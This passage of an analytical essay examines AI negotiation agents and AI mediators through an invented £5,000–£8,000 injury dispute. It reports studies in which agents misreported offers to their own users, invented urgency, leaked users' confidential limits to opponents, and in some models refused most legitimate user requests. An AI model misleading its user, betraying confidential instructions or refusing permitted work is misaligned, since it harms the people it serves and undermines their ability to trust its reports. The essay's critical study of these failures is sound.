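Players had 60 seconds to make an offer, and the model took 10.55 seconds on average to respond. With the coach, they had to draft an offer, wait, read the comments and revise, which Zhu and colleagues estimate took 35 to 40 seconds. Some of the apparent resistance to advice may therefore be due to people running out of time. The delegate had the same delay, but its users didn't have to read or decide anything before it acted. Building an equal pause into every option, or stopping the clock while the model worked, would show how much of the apparent resistance was due to time pressure.

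The average bonus was $4.50, and each player made only three offers with each assistant. A payer with £8,000 at stake would have more reason and more time to check a suggestion, but might also be more anxious and rely more on the adviser. Over many negotiations, people could learn when the model's suggestions are good, which they can't do in three offers.

The model is also older than those now in use. *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around* (Pan, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models, most of them newer, in seven negotiation games, with another model playing the user. When the user explained preferences, answered questions and approved the deal, the payout to the user's side rose by 13.7% on average. It did not rise when the user sent only stock replies such as "I'll leave it to you".

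This seems to contradict the idea that delegates do better without human interference, but the games differ. Pan and colleagues found the largest gains in haggling over a single price and in splitting $100, where one side's gain is the other's loss. They found no clear gain in the two games most like chip trading, in which players divide several kinds of item that they value differently. A user's involvement may therefore help the user win a larger share of the surplus without increasing it much.

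The same experiment revealed a problem with relying on the user's approval. In 14.3% of games with a user present, the agent misreported the negotiation to the user, claimed to have done something it hadn't, or invented urgency to pressure the user. One agent reported an offer of $52 when the other side had offered $48. A payer who can veto a settlement has little protection if the assistant misstates what the claimant offered. Zhu and colleagues propose giving users a short period to cancel a delegate's move, a safeguard that would have the same weakness.

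The other side can also influence a delegate. Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues found in *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (2026) that model negotiators could work out what their opponents wanted but rarely used it to their advantage. The opening figures largely determined where they settled. Handing a negotiation to a model therefore doesn't remove the effect of anchors. A claimant who opens at £9,000 may sway the payer's delegate much as they would sway the payer.

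### How people and models play the same game

Qian and colleagues had 216 people play the chip game with two, three or four colours. They also ran the same games with models from 2024 and with a program built to estimate the other players' values from their replies. In the four-colour version, people and OpenAI's GPT-4o both reached 54% of the maximum surplus. The program reached 73%, which suggests that Zhu and colleagues' model, at just under 60%, had a lot of room to improve.

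People and GPT-4o reached the same total in different ways. People tended to offer even swaps, such as five chips for five, while GPT-4o gave away about 1.7 chips for each one it received in its accepted offers. The player who made a successful offer gained $1.33 on average in the human groups but $0.37 in the GPT-4o groups, where the player who accepted the offer got most of the benefit.

GPT-4o lost little by this generosity, because every group consisted entirely of people or entirely of copies of one model. Each copy made three offers and received generous ones from the others. A GPT-4o delegate facing people who offered even swaps would probably have given away surplus without getting it back. A smaller comparison in *LLM Rationalis?* (2025) found a similar weakness in price bargaining. People settled at $230,000, the middle of the settlement range, while two small models tended towards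 $225,000, the lowest figure the seller would accept.

The operator's instructions can change this style. Qian and colleagues also tried Gemini 2.5 Flash, the model that Zhu and colleagues later used. It traded cautiously, and about 90% of its offers swapped one chip for another. Zhu and colleagues instructed it to avoid very conservative trades "e.g. 1 chip for 1 chip" and gave examples of good offers, such as four chips for four. It then proposed the large trades that they credit for the delegate's success. The two studies' instructions also differed in other ways, so that guidance may not explain the whole change.

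Players could read the delegate's reasons, but they couldn't tell it to be bolder or more careful. Qian and colleagues describe a study by Imas, Lee and Misra in which people wrote their own instructions for agents, and the results varied more than when people bargained in person. Zhu and colleagues gave everyone's delegate the same instructions, so the operator's choices affected every game in which someone used the delegate.

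In this experiment that choice served the players, because the model was instructed to earn as much as possible for its user. An operator who collected a fee on every completed trade might prefer GPT-4o's style of making generous offers that the other side would readily accept. A player could reject such an offer if the adviser suggested it, but the delegate would already have sent it.

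## When only one side has the assistant, or the assistant serves someone else

Every player in the chip game had access to the same loyal assistant, but people outside the laboratory may not. In the invented dispute, the payer might have an assistant while the claimant has none. The claimant might have a loyal assistant that is badly tuned, for example to settle too quickly. Or the payer's insurer might supply the claimant's assistant and instruct it to keep settlements low, which would make it disloyal. Any of these could reduce the settlement from £6,500 to £6,000. Better access helps a claimant who has no assistant, and testing can catch bad tuning, but a claimant with a disloyal assistant needs one run by a different operator.

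### Unequal access

An experiment with 120 senior executives compared business negotiations in which both sides, one side or neither had a language model. Its author presents the results in *Why AI Gives Negotiators 48% Better Outcomes (Even Without Trust)*, an episode of the podcast AI meets Negotiation Expertise. The executives trained for two and a half hours in using a model for negotiation, then had an hour to prepare. They could ask the model what the other side might want, rehearse against it and prepare replies to likely objections. The negotiation lasted 35 minutes, with one three-minute timeout for consulting the model, so the experiment mainly tested the model's use in preparation.

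Buyers did 48.2% better when only they had a model, and sellers did 40.6% better when only they had one. When both sides had one, their joint gains were 84.4% higher than in negotiations without a model, and the two sides' gains differed by only 2.2%.

The 84.4% figure has a clear baseline, but the other two are "compared to their counterparts", which could mean either their opponents in the negotiation or unassisted people in the same role. The difference matters. Suppose the payer and claimant in the invented dispute would normally settle at £6,500, with each getting £1,500 of the surplus.

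- If an assisted payer gets 48.2% more than the claimant, the payer's share is £1,791 and the case settles at £6,209.
- If an assisted payer gets 48.2% more than an unassisted payer would, the payer's share is £2,223 and the case settles at £5,777.

The model is worth £291 to the payer on the first reading and £723 on the second. The episode's title, with its "48% better outcomes", suggests the larger effect, but the wording of the result fits the smaller one at least as well.

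The experiment was also small. If the executives negotiated one against one, there were 60 pairs, or 15 in each of the four arrangements (no model, buyer only, seller only, both) if they were divided evenly. With so few pairs, a couple of unusual deals could noticeably change an average. Training could also explain some of the advantage, unless the executives without a model received something equivalent. The author develops AI workflow systems for sales and procurement teams, and so has an interest in the result. One-sided help plausibly gives an advantage, but this experiment can't support a figure as precise as 48.2%.

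The joint gains don't carry over to a dispute about one sum of money, though two assistants might prevent an impasse. If the assistants' advantages cancel out, the parties still settle at £6,500 and have paid for two assistants. Neither party can safely give up their assistant while the other keeps theirs, because they may lose several hundred pounds.

It isn't clear how the models increased joint gains either. Executives shared 28.7% more information when both sides had a model, which would normally help them find trades that suit both. But among the pairs where both sides had one, those that shared more information had lower joint gains.

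### Did people with weaker agents notice?

Even when everyone has an assistant, some people may have better ones. In *Project Deal* (2026), Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, tested this on 69 of its employees. Claude interviewed each employee for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to sell and buy, and at what prices. Each employee's agent then traded real belongings, from a snowboard to a bag of ping-pong balls, with a $100 budget and no further contact with the employee.

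The agents traded in four separate copies of the market. In two, everyone had Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's strongest model. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest, instead. People didn't know which model they had or which copy of the market would count. They learned only after a survey that the one that counted was an all-Opus market, so nobody lost money because of a weaker agent.

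In the mixed markets, people with Opus completed about two more deals each than people with Haiku. For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more than a Haiku seller, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer. An item would therefore sell for $5.13 more with an Opus seller and a Haiku buyer than with a Haiku seller and an Opus buyer, a difference of about a quarter of the average price of $20.05. These price estimates cover only completed sales, and Anthropic notes that they may overstate the effect if Opus found better opportunities. In one example, Haiku asked $40 for a lab-grown ruby and a buyer talked the price down to $35, while Opus asked $60 and several buyers bid the price up to $65.

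People with the weaker agent didn't seem to notice. Participants rated the fairness of each deal from 1 to 7, where 4 meant it favoured neither side and 1 and 7 meant it was unfair to one side or the other. Deals by Opus averaged 4.05 and deals by Haiku 4.06. Satisfaction was 0.22 points higher with Opus on a seven-point scale, but chance could easily produce that difference.

The survey is weaker evidence than those near-identical averages suggest, because complaints of unfairness in opposite directions cancel out on such a scale. In another question, people ranked the four sets of purchases and sales. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred the results from Opus and 11 preferred those from Haiku. The majority was in the expected direction, but at least 20 would have had to prefer Opus for the result to be statistically significant by the usual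 test. Some people may have noticed a difference, but the group was too small to show it.

Still, they could easily miss it, because the agents bought and sold different things in each market, which makes a difference of a few dollars on one item hard to spot. A real user would have even less to go on. These participants saw all four results, but a claimant sees only one settlement and can't tell whether £6,000 is a good result without knowing what a better assistant would have obtained.

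Telling the agent to bargain hard didn't make up for a weak model. Buyers who gave aggressive instructions paid no less. Sellers who gave them got about $6 more per item, but nearly all of that came from the higher asking prices they had named in the interview.

Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026) followed with a market in second-hand books. After a five-minute chat with the person it represented, each agent ranked ten books by how much that person would like them. The agents' rankings agreed with people's own on 61% of pairs of books, compared with 50% for guessing. Anthropic considers this surprisingly good for such a short chat, but attributes most of the market's failings to what the agents didn't know about people. When Anthropic reran the market with other models and instructions, the model again affected negotiating outcomes more than the instructions did.

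An agent can also do worse with a complete written brief than with a person to ask. In Pan and colleagues' games, a user's involvement raised payouts by 13.7%, even though agents without a user had the same preferences in writing. When the user answered questions only at the start, payouts rose by 7.0%. The users were simulated, but the result suggests that answering an agent's questions beforehand is worthwhile even if the agent then works alone.

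### A setting that decides the split

Aggressive instructions may have failed in *Project Deal* because they changed how agents talked more than they changed the agents' goals. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* reports the effects of changing the goal itself. In 9,840 negotiations between models, a buyer and a seller agreed on a quantity of goods and a payment. In most of them, the prompt included a patience setting, which is the fraction of a deal's value that remains if the agent waits one more round. For example, a profit of £1,000 is worth £900 to the agent a round later at a setting of 0.9, but only £400 at 0.4.

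A standard model of bargaining by alternating offers, published by Ariel Rubinstein in 1982, shows why this should matter. Suppose the payer's agent in the invented dispute has a patience of 0.9 and the claimant's 0.4, and each knows both settings and both limits. Let *p* be the part of the surplus the payer keeps when the payer proposes, and *c* the part the claimant keeps when the claimant proposes. Each must offer the other just enough to make waiting pointless:

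- p = 1 − 0.4c
- c = 1 − 0.9p

The solution is p = 0.94. If the payer proposes first, the payer keeps about £2,812 of the £3,000 surplus and the case settles at £5,188. With the settings swapped, the payer keeps only £469 and the case settles at £7,531. The parties' limits and the real cost of waiting are the same in both cases.

The language models moved in the predicted direction but stayed closer to an even split than predicted. Buyers got 70.9% of the surplus when they were the patient side and 40.2% when the seller was. In the invented dispute, those shares would mean settlements of £5,873 and £6,794, so changing which side is patient would shift £921 between the parties.

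Patience accounted for 90% of the explained variance in an analysis of 1,998 of the negotiations, which also considered the buyer's type of demand, who proposed first, and the model's capability tier. But the four factors together explained only 15% of the variation in buyers' shares, so patience explained about 14% of the total. The analysis also left out which company made the model, although that mattered about as much as patience when each model bargained with a copy of itself. Buyers got 40% of the surplus on average with OpenAI's models, 50% with Google's and 70% with Alibaba's Qwen models. That is a range of 30 percentage points, compared with 31 from swapping the patience settings.

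When the three companies' best models bargained with one another, patience moved the buyer's share by about 35 points, while swapping which model bought and which sold moved it by 7 to 18 points. Google's Gemini 3 Pro got 67% of the surplus as a buyer and 48% as a seller. Qwen3-Max, also a top model, kept only 27% as a seller, so a high capability rank didn't guarantee a good share.

Within one company's range, the stronger model did tend to get more of the surplus. When GPT-5.2 sold to the weaker GPT-5-mini, the buyer got 35% of the surplus. When they switched roles, the buyer got 52%. This fits *Project Deal*, where both models came from Anthropic. But "provider" may be too broad a label for the other differences. The buyer's share ranged from 53% to 91% among the three Qwen models, so a user would learn more from testing the particular model than from knowing which company made it.

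Suppose the insurer in the invented dispute gives claimants a free agent and sets its patience to 0.4, perhaps because it believes injured people want their money soon. A claimant who could easily wait a year would never see this number. The agent might argue for more and explain each concession sensibly, yet still settle hundreds of pounds too low. If the insurer also chose the model, it would have a second way to affect the split without instructing the agent to work against the claimant.

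This example goes further than the experiment, where the agents knew each other's patience and a seller could exploit a buyer's impatience. Nobody has shown that a hidden setting has the same effect, although an agent that discounts the future heavily has reason to concede even if the other side does not know its setting. Commercial procurement agents also usually work from permitted ranges and fallback rules instead of a patience number. An instruction to close cases within two days might have a similar effect, but that needs to be tested separately.

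Even an operator who wants the best for the user can choose badly, because giving the agent the user's true patience doesn't always produce the best result. When the true value was 0.9, an accurate prompt worked best on average for all nine models as sellers, but five of the nine earned more as buyers if the prompt understated it. When the true value was 0.7, seven of the nine did better as sellers if the prompt overstated it. The researchers picked the best of three settings after seeing the results, which exaggerates how much an operator could gain. Still, the results suggest that operators should test a setting with the model and role in which people will use it, and that a poor settlement doesn't prove the operator had bad intent.

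### Opening habits and lapses in arithmetic

Models make different opening offers, which probably explains some of the difference in their shares. Gemini 3 Pro's first offers claimed 82–92% of the surplus. GPT-5.2 reasoned about fair splits, and Qwen3-Max, as a seller, mostly replied with its costs plus a margin. In the invented dispute, a payer's agent that opened like Gemini would offer around £5,300 if it had the claimant's limit. Pan and colleagues likewise found a strong correlation between an agent's opening offer and its payout.

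These habits can persist even when the situation calls for something else. *LLM Rationalis?* compared people with four models and varied how much bargaining power each side had. People adapted, but the models kept anchoring at the extremes of the settlement range regardless of their leverage. An agent might therefore make the same opening demand for a claimant with unusually good evidence as for one with almost none.

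Agents can be anchored too, as the previous section showed when models settled near the opening figures. Reasoning, in which a model works through a problem before answering, seems to protect a user's reservation value better than it protects their share of the surplus. In the supply-chain negotiations, every agent had instructions to refuse a loss-making contract, yet the two models without reasoning produced such contracts in 36% and 20% of their negotiations. The highest rate among the seven reasoning models was 2.9%. But giving GPT-5.2 more room to reason made it faster without changing how the surplus was divided. These results don't establish that reasoning models resist anchors better.

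### Disloyalty, intended or not

An agent can serve the other side even if nobody wants it to. Li and Shi (2026), in *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?*, trace this to a tendency to help whoever is talking. That is useful in a chatbot, but in a negotiation the person talking is often the opponent. In their example, a car seller asks $15,000, would accept $12,000 and tells the agent to keep that minimum secret. The buyer asks for the lowest acceptable price, and the agent reveals it. When the buyer then offers $11,500 and threatens to leave, the agent accepts and adds that the seller seems pretty motivated.

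Li and Shi tested 13 models on tasks like this, with a counterparty that pressed for secrets and concessions. Nine models failed in fewer than 20% of trials. On new tasks, the models in this group still revealed something confidential in 18% of trials, including a private limit in 9%. Two thirds of those trials had explicit loyalty instructions in the prompt. The rates would presumably be lower with an opponent who didn't probe, but an experienced insurer has good reason to probe. A payer who learned that the claimant would take £5,000 could offer £5,100, which is £1,400 less than an even split.

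Some models leaked information in only about 1% of trials but refused their own user's legitimate requests in 82%. Stricter instructions and extra training mostly reduced one failure while increasing the other. Li works at Pine AI, which sells an agent that negotiates bills, so the company has a stake in how people define and measure loyalty. But *Loyal Agents* (2026) describes similar leaks. In a rental negotiation, GPT-5.5 disclosed the user's budget and lease constraints, and in financial-advice scenarios it changed its recommendations in response to invented endorsements and false urgency. According to the paper, a completely silent agent may also be unable to finish the task. For instance, a tenant's agent has to reveal something about dates to find a lease that suits both sides.

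Pan and colleagues found that having a user present roughly doubled the rate at which agents misled or improperly pressured the other side. The agents also gave users the false reports described earlier. Neither kind of misconduct was related to payouts, so an operator who checked only settlement figures would miss both.

Deliberate disloyalty is harder to study because the operator can choose advice that is easy to defend. In the closest large test, *Who's Aligned to Whom?* by Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin, 50 specialists analysed data with an AI agent and recommended whether to continue a policy. Coin flips determined which of two reasonable options the agent would favour on each of four analytical decisions and on the recommendation. The agent argued honestly for its option, but the specialists didn't know it had been chosen at random. They followed the agent on 86% of the analytical decisions,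 compared with the 50% expected by chance. When later asked to justify their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments and only 15% mentioned the agent. More than half rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's.

These specialists had no opponent and no money of their own at stake. A claimant might be more suspicious, particularly of an assistant supplied by the payer's insurer, but would probably also know less about valuing claims than the specialists knew about data. The settlement range offers the same kind of choice as the experiment, because there are reasonable arguments for both £6,000 and £7,000. An insurer's adviser could recommend £6,000 every time, citing the missing receipts, the delay and the risk of losing in court, without saying anything false.

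## Settlement proposals written by AI mediators

A mediator faces the same choice between £6,000 and £7,000, but proposes the figure to both sides at once. In a mediator's proposal, each party privately accepts or rejects the same set of terms. Quinn (2014) gives the example of a plaintiff who demands $250,000 and a defendant who offers $190,000, and neither will move further. The mediator proposes a figure in between. If both accept, the case settles. Otherwise the mediator tells them only that there is no settlement, so a party can accept without showing its opponent how far it would go.

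The secrecy is only partial. Advocate Magazine's *Mediator settlement proposals* points out that a party who accepts the proposal and then hears that the case hasn't settled knows the other side refused. A party who refuses doesn't learn the other side's answer.

### Why the choice of figure matters

In the invented dispute, with its limits of £5,000 and £8,000, both parties would accept either £5,500 or £7,500. Whoever picks the figure can therefore move £2,000 from one party to the other and still settle the case. In blind bidding, the parties' own bids produce the settlement, but here they can only accept or refuse the mediator's proposal. An operator who judged a mediator by its settlement rate would see no difference between the two figures.

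Mediators disagree about what the proposed figure should represent. *Mediator's Proposal*, an article on Mediate.com, contrasts proposing what the case is worth with proposing what will settle it. Quinn describes the second approach, in which the mediator looks for the number both sides are most likely to accept, without making a legal evaluation. According to the law firm Foley & Lardner, mediators often propose the midpoint of the last two offers to show neutrality. In Quinn's example, the midpoint would be $220,000.

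Proposing the figure that both sides are most likely to accept favours whoever needs the deal less. Suppose the defendant would pay up to £8,000, and the claimant, who would otherwise accept no less than £5,000, is behind on the rent and would take £3,000. A mediator who can only estimate these limits has the best chance of agreement near the middle of the range, which falls from £6,500 to £5,500. The claimant then gets £1,000 less for an equally strong claim. A language model instructed to settle as many cases as possible would have the same reason to pick the lower figure.

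### When people refuse a good deal

All this assumes that each party accepts anything better than its reservation value. But some people refuse terms they find unfair, even when accepting would leave them better off.

In *Do Humans Bargain Differently with AI?*, Fu, Hanaki and Wang (2026) describe an experiment at the University of Osaka in which two players had up to three stages to divide 100 points. When OpenAI's GPT-5.4 made the opening offer, it nearly always offered the other player 40. Refusing could not gain that player anything, because their points would lose 60% of their value at the next stage, so even all 100 would have been worth only 40. Players still refused 14% of the model's offers of less than half. Their counteroffers would have brought them the equivalent of about 32 points on average.

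Refusals like these limit how far a mediator can steer the parties. Suppose the payer would accept any of the figures below, but the claimant may refuse the lower ones as unfair.

| Proposal | Chance that the claimant accepts | Payer's gain if the case settles | Payer's expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| £5,500 | 70% | £2,500 | £1,750 |
| £6,000 | 90% | £2,000 | £1,800 |
| £6,500 | 100% | £1,500 | £1,500 |

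An operator who secretly favoured the payer would now choose £6,000 over £5,500. The claimant would get £500 less than with an even split, and one case in ten would end without a settlement. Steering would then show up in the settlement rate, which it doesn't if people accept anything above their limits.

The protection is probably weaker in a real dispute than in Fu and colleagues' Osaka study, where players knew that there were 100 points and could see that 40 was less than half. A claimant who doesn't know the most the payer would agree to pay can't make that comparison, and may think a £5,500 settlement is fair only because it is halfway between the last two offers.

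A party may also refuse an acceptable figure, hoping for a better one. Human mediators discourage this by making only one proposal. Guidance from the federal court for the Southern District of New York (2024) describes the proposal as an "end game" step that ends, or at least compromises, the mediator's ability to act as a neutral. The mediator should generally have no further role afterwards, though both parties can ask for more mediation.

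Software can produce another proposal in seconds, and the order of its proposals could decide the whole split. Suppose both parties in the invented dispute answer honestly. If the software starts at £4,000 and rises by £250 at a time, the claimant first says yes at £5,000 and the payer keeps the entire surplus. If it starts at £9,000 and comes down, the payer first says yes at £8,000 and the claimant gets the entire surplus. Parties who noticed the pattern would hold out, but first-time users might not notice it. An operator could prevent this by fixing the number of proposals in advance and telling both sides.

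### Twelve correct predictions

In May 2025 a mediator reported in Wolters Kluwer's *AI can now resolve commercial disputes. Is the world ready?* that a language model had proposed a figure within 10% of the real settlement in each of 12 anonymised disputes. The model worked from the documents in each case, and a series of prompts had it write a summary, list the possible outcomes at trial, estimate the probability of each, calculate an expected value and propose a settlement figure.

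In the invented dispute, suppose the claimant has a 65% chance of winning £10,000 at trial, and each side would spend £1,500 on costs it couldn't recover. The expected award is £6,500, so going to trial is worth £5,000 to the claimant after costs and would cost the payer £8,000 on average. These amounts are their reservation values. The model might then propose a settlement of £6,500.

Each percentage point in the probability is worth £100. A model that put the claimant's chances at 60% would propose £6,000, and one that put them at 70% would propose £7,000. Few people could prove either estimate wrong. If the parties believe the estimate, it also changes the least the claimant will accept and the most the payer will pay. At 55%, the claimant's minimum falls to £4,000 and the payer's maximum to £7,000. A mediator with a convincing forecast can therefore move both the settlement range and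 the point within it where the parties settle.

The mediator's result of 12 out of 12 is impressive, but its prompts were carefully refined first. If they were refined on the same 12 disputes, they may work less well on new ones. The task would also have been easier if the documents included offers the parties had already exchanged.

Even a perfect score on new cases wouldn't show that the proposals were fair. Past settlements reflect the parties' bargaining power as well as the merits. If an insurer usually pays people without lawyers £1,000 less for the same injury, the most accurate model will propose £1,000 less for them. The 10% margin also means an operator could consistently favour one side and still pass the test. For a settlement of £6,500, any proposal from £5,850 to £7,150 counts as correct, a £1,300 range equal to 43% of the surplus.

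The test also doesn't show whether the model's figure would have influenced the parties, because they settled without seeing it. They might have ignored it, or it might have led them to a different settlement. The mediator doubted that most people would trust a number that seemed to have no basis. His experimental service, Claudius ADR, therefore starts with a short summary and moves on to more sophisticated analysis before offering to propose a figure. Parties may well take a proposal more seriously if they see that the model has understood their case. But a good summary supports £6,000 and £7,000 equally, so the trust it earns would make either figure more persuasive.

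### From preferred messages to live disputes

Most early research on AI mediators asked onlookers to rate their messages. *Robots in the Middle* (Tan, Westermann and colleagues, 2024) compared messages by GPT-4o with human ones in 50 invented disputes. Evaluators rated the model's message as equal or better in 84% of cases. Neither the human writers nor the evaluators had experience as mediators. The evaluators marked down some human messages for proposing very specific solutions or assigning blame, so the model did well partly because it avoided the kind of proposal that gives a mediator the most power.

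In *Can LLMs Mediate Synchronous Dispute Dialogues?* (2026), Hale, Kim and colleagues used KODIS, a collection of simulated disputes about a basketball jersey. The buyer believes the seller sent the wrong jersey, the seller refuses a refund, and each has posted a bad review of the other. Of 106 people who compared a message from GPT-4 with one from a novice human mediator, 71 preferred GPT-4's.

In the same paper's second study, novices mediated 98 live disputes. Hale and colleagues then worked out when GPT-4o would have spoken. In the half of the disputes where the novice's timing was most like the model's, 11% ended in impasse, compared with 29% in the other half. The model took no part in the disputes, so this is only indirect evidence for AI mediation. Similar timing may also be a sign of an easy case, because a novice and a model would both say little in a friendly dispute.

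Hale and Gratch (2026), in *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes*, tested an AI mediator in live disputes. The 164 participants played the seller against GPT-4o as the buyer, with either a GPT-5-based mediator, a novice human mediator or no mediator. Disputes ended in impasse 47% of the time with the AI mediator, 58% with the human and 54% with no mediator. These differences could easily be due to chance. By a rough calculation, the results are consistent with the AI mediator lowering the impasse rate by as much as 25 percentage points, compared with no mediator, or raising it by as much as 11. So although onlookers prefer AI messages, AI mediation has not yet been shown to increase settlements.

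The AI mediator could speak after every message, and it suggested a trade-off at 38% of these opportunities, compared with 7% for the novice mediators. A trade-off can leave both sides better off when they care about different things. The buyer and seller each divided 100 points among their aims, and both the AI and the novices could see these priorities. The buyer always put 57 points on a refund, while sellers put an average of 39 on avoiding one and 30 on getting the buyer's review removed.

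Three possible agreements show what a mediator could do with this information. In all three, both sides remove their reviews and apologise; only the refund differs. The scores use Hale and Gratch's formula and the average seller's priorities.

| Refund | Buyer's points | Seller's points | Joint total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 86.0 | 45.4 | 131.4 |
| Partial | 57.5 | 64.9 | 122.4 |
| None | 29.0 | 84.3 | 113.3 |

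Walking away scores zero, so all three agreements are better for both sides than an impasse. The full refund gives the highest total, but it leaves the seller with 39 fewer points than no refund. A mediator who always chose the highest total would favour the buyer here, only because the buyer cares more about one issue. The human mediators had a reason to seek the highest total, since their bonus depended on how much of the possible joint gain an agreement achieved.

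Hale and Gratch report that the AI mediator was better than the novices at finding joint gains when the two sides' priorities differed most. The evidence is borderline (p = 0.056). Because walking away scored zero, the AI's higher scores might come from more agreements in those disputes rather than better ones.

Specific suggestions can also settle points that nobody has raised. In both examples of the AI mediator's trade-offs that the paper prints, the buyer pays the return postage if the jersey goes back for a full refund. Postage wasn't one of the issues the experiment asked the parties to resolve. Two examples don't establish a bias towards sellers, but a buyer who is arguing about a refund and an apology could easily accept the postage as part of the package, as people do with default terms in a form contract.

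Sellers' messages also became less negative after the AI mediator spoke. Their combined score for anger, fear and sadness fell from 0.24 to 0.18 on a scale from 0 to 1, with no significant fall after a novice's message. Another language model scored these emotions, and its scores matched human ratings only moderately well. Calmer sellers may find it easier to see a good trade, but they may also be readier to accept a poor one, and an average emotion score can't distinguish these effects.

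### Does it matter that the author is an AI?

Park (2025), in *Mediating under the Shadow of AI*, tested reactions to AI in court-annexed mediation, which a court arranges but where the parties remain free to refuse. The online experiment at Hanyang University Law School had 1,000 participants and examined two roles for AI, conducting the mediation as a chatbot and drafting the settlement plan. Participants were sceptical at first but much less so after going through the process and reading the plan. They often judged the AI's plans fairer and more accurate than human-written ones. Yet neither the chatbot nor the AI's plan significantly changed their willingness to accept or their satisfaction with the mediation.

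These findings are compatible, because a person can think a plan is fair and still hope for more money. The experiment might also have missed a modest effect. If 500 people had read each kind of plan and accepted or rejected it, only a difference of about six percentage points or more in acceptance rates would have been statistically significant. If the AI's plans had different terms from the human ones, the fairness ratings would reflect those terms as well as who wrote the plans.

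A small effect of authorship benefits an operator, who can replace a human author with a model and still choose the figure. Park's comparison doesn't measure how much the choice of figure affects what people agree to. Measuring that would require showing people different figures from the same author.

In *Mediating under the Shadow of AI*, a general explanation increased acceptance when a chatbot conducted the mediation, but a case-specific explanation reduced it when a human had written the proposal. This may be because case-specific explanations give people something to dispute. A claimant who reads that the figure is low because of missing receipts can argue about the receipts, but has little to say against a general description of how the system works. If so, an operator who tests explanations only for acceptance may end up with the ones that tell people least about their own case.

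People seem to object more to AI when it has the power to impose a result. In *Having Your Day in Robot Court*, Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia (2022) found that people considered proceedings before an AI judge less fair than those before a human one. Giving the parties a hearing and making the decision easier to interpret narrowed the gap, which seemed to come mainly from doubts about the AI's accuracy and thoroughness. Park's participants may have warmed to AI mediation because seeing what it produced eased similar doubts. They could also reject the AI's proposals, unlike a judge's ruling.

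Godazgar and colleagues found that players with an AI label earned less, but this penalty may not apply to mediators. Those players wanted a share of the points, and about 71% of the shortfall came from worse terms in the deals they joined, with the rest due to exclusion from deals. A mediator takes no share, so the parties have nothing to withhold from it. The penalty might matter if the payer's insurer supplied the mediator and the claimant saw it as the insurer's negotiator. It could then last, because the gap in the experiment didn't clearly shrink over ten rounds with the same partners.

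The Osaka experiment measured both what people offer an AI and what they accept from one. As proposers, players offered an average of 38 points to the model and 42 to a person. As responders, they accepted 86% of the model's offers of less than half and 85% of such offers from people. The responder results are more relevant to mediation, where the parties only have to accept or refuse a proposal, and they show no sign that labelling an offer as the model's affects whether people accept it.

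In another version of the experiment, players knew that their own payment might depend on what an AI had earned against someone else. Acceptance of the model's low offers rose to 98%, and Fu and colleagues think this was because a refusal could now hurt a person. Refusing a mediator's proposal always affects another party, but the claimant may feel less generous towards the person who caused the damage than a student feels towards a stranger in a laboratory. Each version had only 26 players, who answered several offers each, so the percentages are less certain than if every offer had gone to a different player.

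Whether people feel fairly treated is a separate question from whether they accept a settlement. In *Can Computers Be Fair?*, Sela (2018) proposed a way to measure how fair people find an online procedure and used it to compare software and humans as mediators and as arbitrators. A good experience of the procedure is valuable in itself, particularly for people who would otherwise give up on a claim, but it doesn't show who got the surplus.

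### AI mediation in use

The creator of Claudius ADR doubted in 2025 that the world was ready for AI to resolve disputes, but expected this to change once large law firms and dispute resolution providers openly advertised their use of AI.

Courts' use of algorithms is better documented than their use of AI proposals. Vertin (2024), writing for Ohio State University's law school, reports that some American state courts have used algorithm-based dispute resolution for small money claims, traffic tickets and some family cases, which could mean anything from sorting claims to suggesting terms. Vertin also describes a "supportive" use of AI, in which the parties still work with a mediator. A human mediator who sees the model's figure first could correct a bad one, but might also anchor on it and present it to the parties as an independent judgment.

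Companies have gone further with AI that bargains for one side than with AI mediators. Fu and colleagues mention Walmart's chatbots, which negotiate prices and terms with suppliers, and a bot that haggles with customers of the clothing retailer ASOS. A supplier knows that Walmart's chatbot represents Walmart, but a claimant has reason to expect neutrality when a mediator proposes a figure.

In construction disputes, an adjudicator's decision can bind the parties temporarily so that work continues, and a court or arbitrator can overturn it later. The creator of Claudius ADR suggests that AI might already be suitable for this role. Whoever sets the figure in such a decision would have more power than a mediator proposing one, because the decision would take effect without the parties' agreement. Suppose an AI adjudicator awarded £5,500 to a claimant who could get £6,500 in court. If going to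 court meant more than £1,000 in unrecoverable costs, the claimant would be better off letting the award stand.

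## When assistance becomes undue influence

An AI mediator that proposes £5,500 and an insurer's adviser that recommends £6,000 can each lead a claimant to settle below the £6,500 midpoint without making a threat or a false statement. In the ordinary sense, this influence is undue if it stops the agreement from being the claimant's own free and informed choice. In contract law, "undue influence" is a narrower doctrine, and mediators' ethical codes and EU law set different limits. A claimant who lost £500 this way would struggle to meet nearly all of these tests, for different reasons.

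### Contract law

The leading English authority is *Royal Bank of Scotland v. Etridge* (2001), in which the House of Lords decided eight appeals together. In each case, a wife had put up her share of the family home as security for debts owed by her husband or his company, and later claimed she had signed under his undue influence. Lord Nicholls, whose opinion all the other judges supported, held that a transaction cannot stand if the consent behind it "ought not fairly to be treated as the expression of a person's free will".

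Actual undue influence means improper pressure, such as an unlawful threat. But undue influence can also come from a relationship, typically when one person trusts another to look after their affairs and the trusted person puts their own interests first. This kind of abuse may not involve a threat or even an argument, because the trusting person is already inclined to agree.

Abuse of trust is hard to prove, so courts will sometimes presume it. The complainant must show that they trusted the other party with their financial affairs, and that the transaction calls for an explanation. The other party then has to produce evidence that it behaved fairly. For some relationships, such as solicitor and client, courts assume the influence without proof, but the complainant must still show that the transaction calls for an explanation. Lord Nicholls observed that without this requirement, courts would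 have to be suspicious of every Christmas present from a child to a parent.

If the payer's insurer gives the claimant an adviser that recommends £6,000, and the claimant accepts, the claimant might well be able to show trust, particularly if the screen calls the adviser "your settlement assistant". The figure is a bigger obstacle because it is £1,000 above the claimant's minimum and only £500 below the midpoint, and people often settle for less than a claim is worth to avoid a trial. Even accepting £5,100 could look like caution. The presumption helps people who have made a strange bargain, so it may not help someone whom a tool has steered towards one that looks ordinary.

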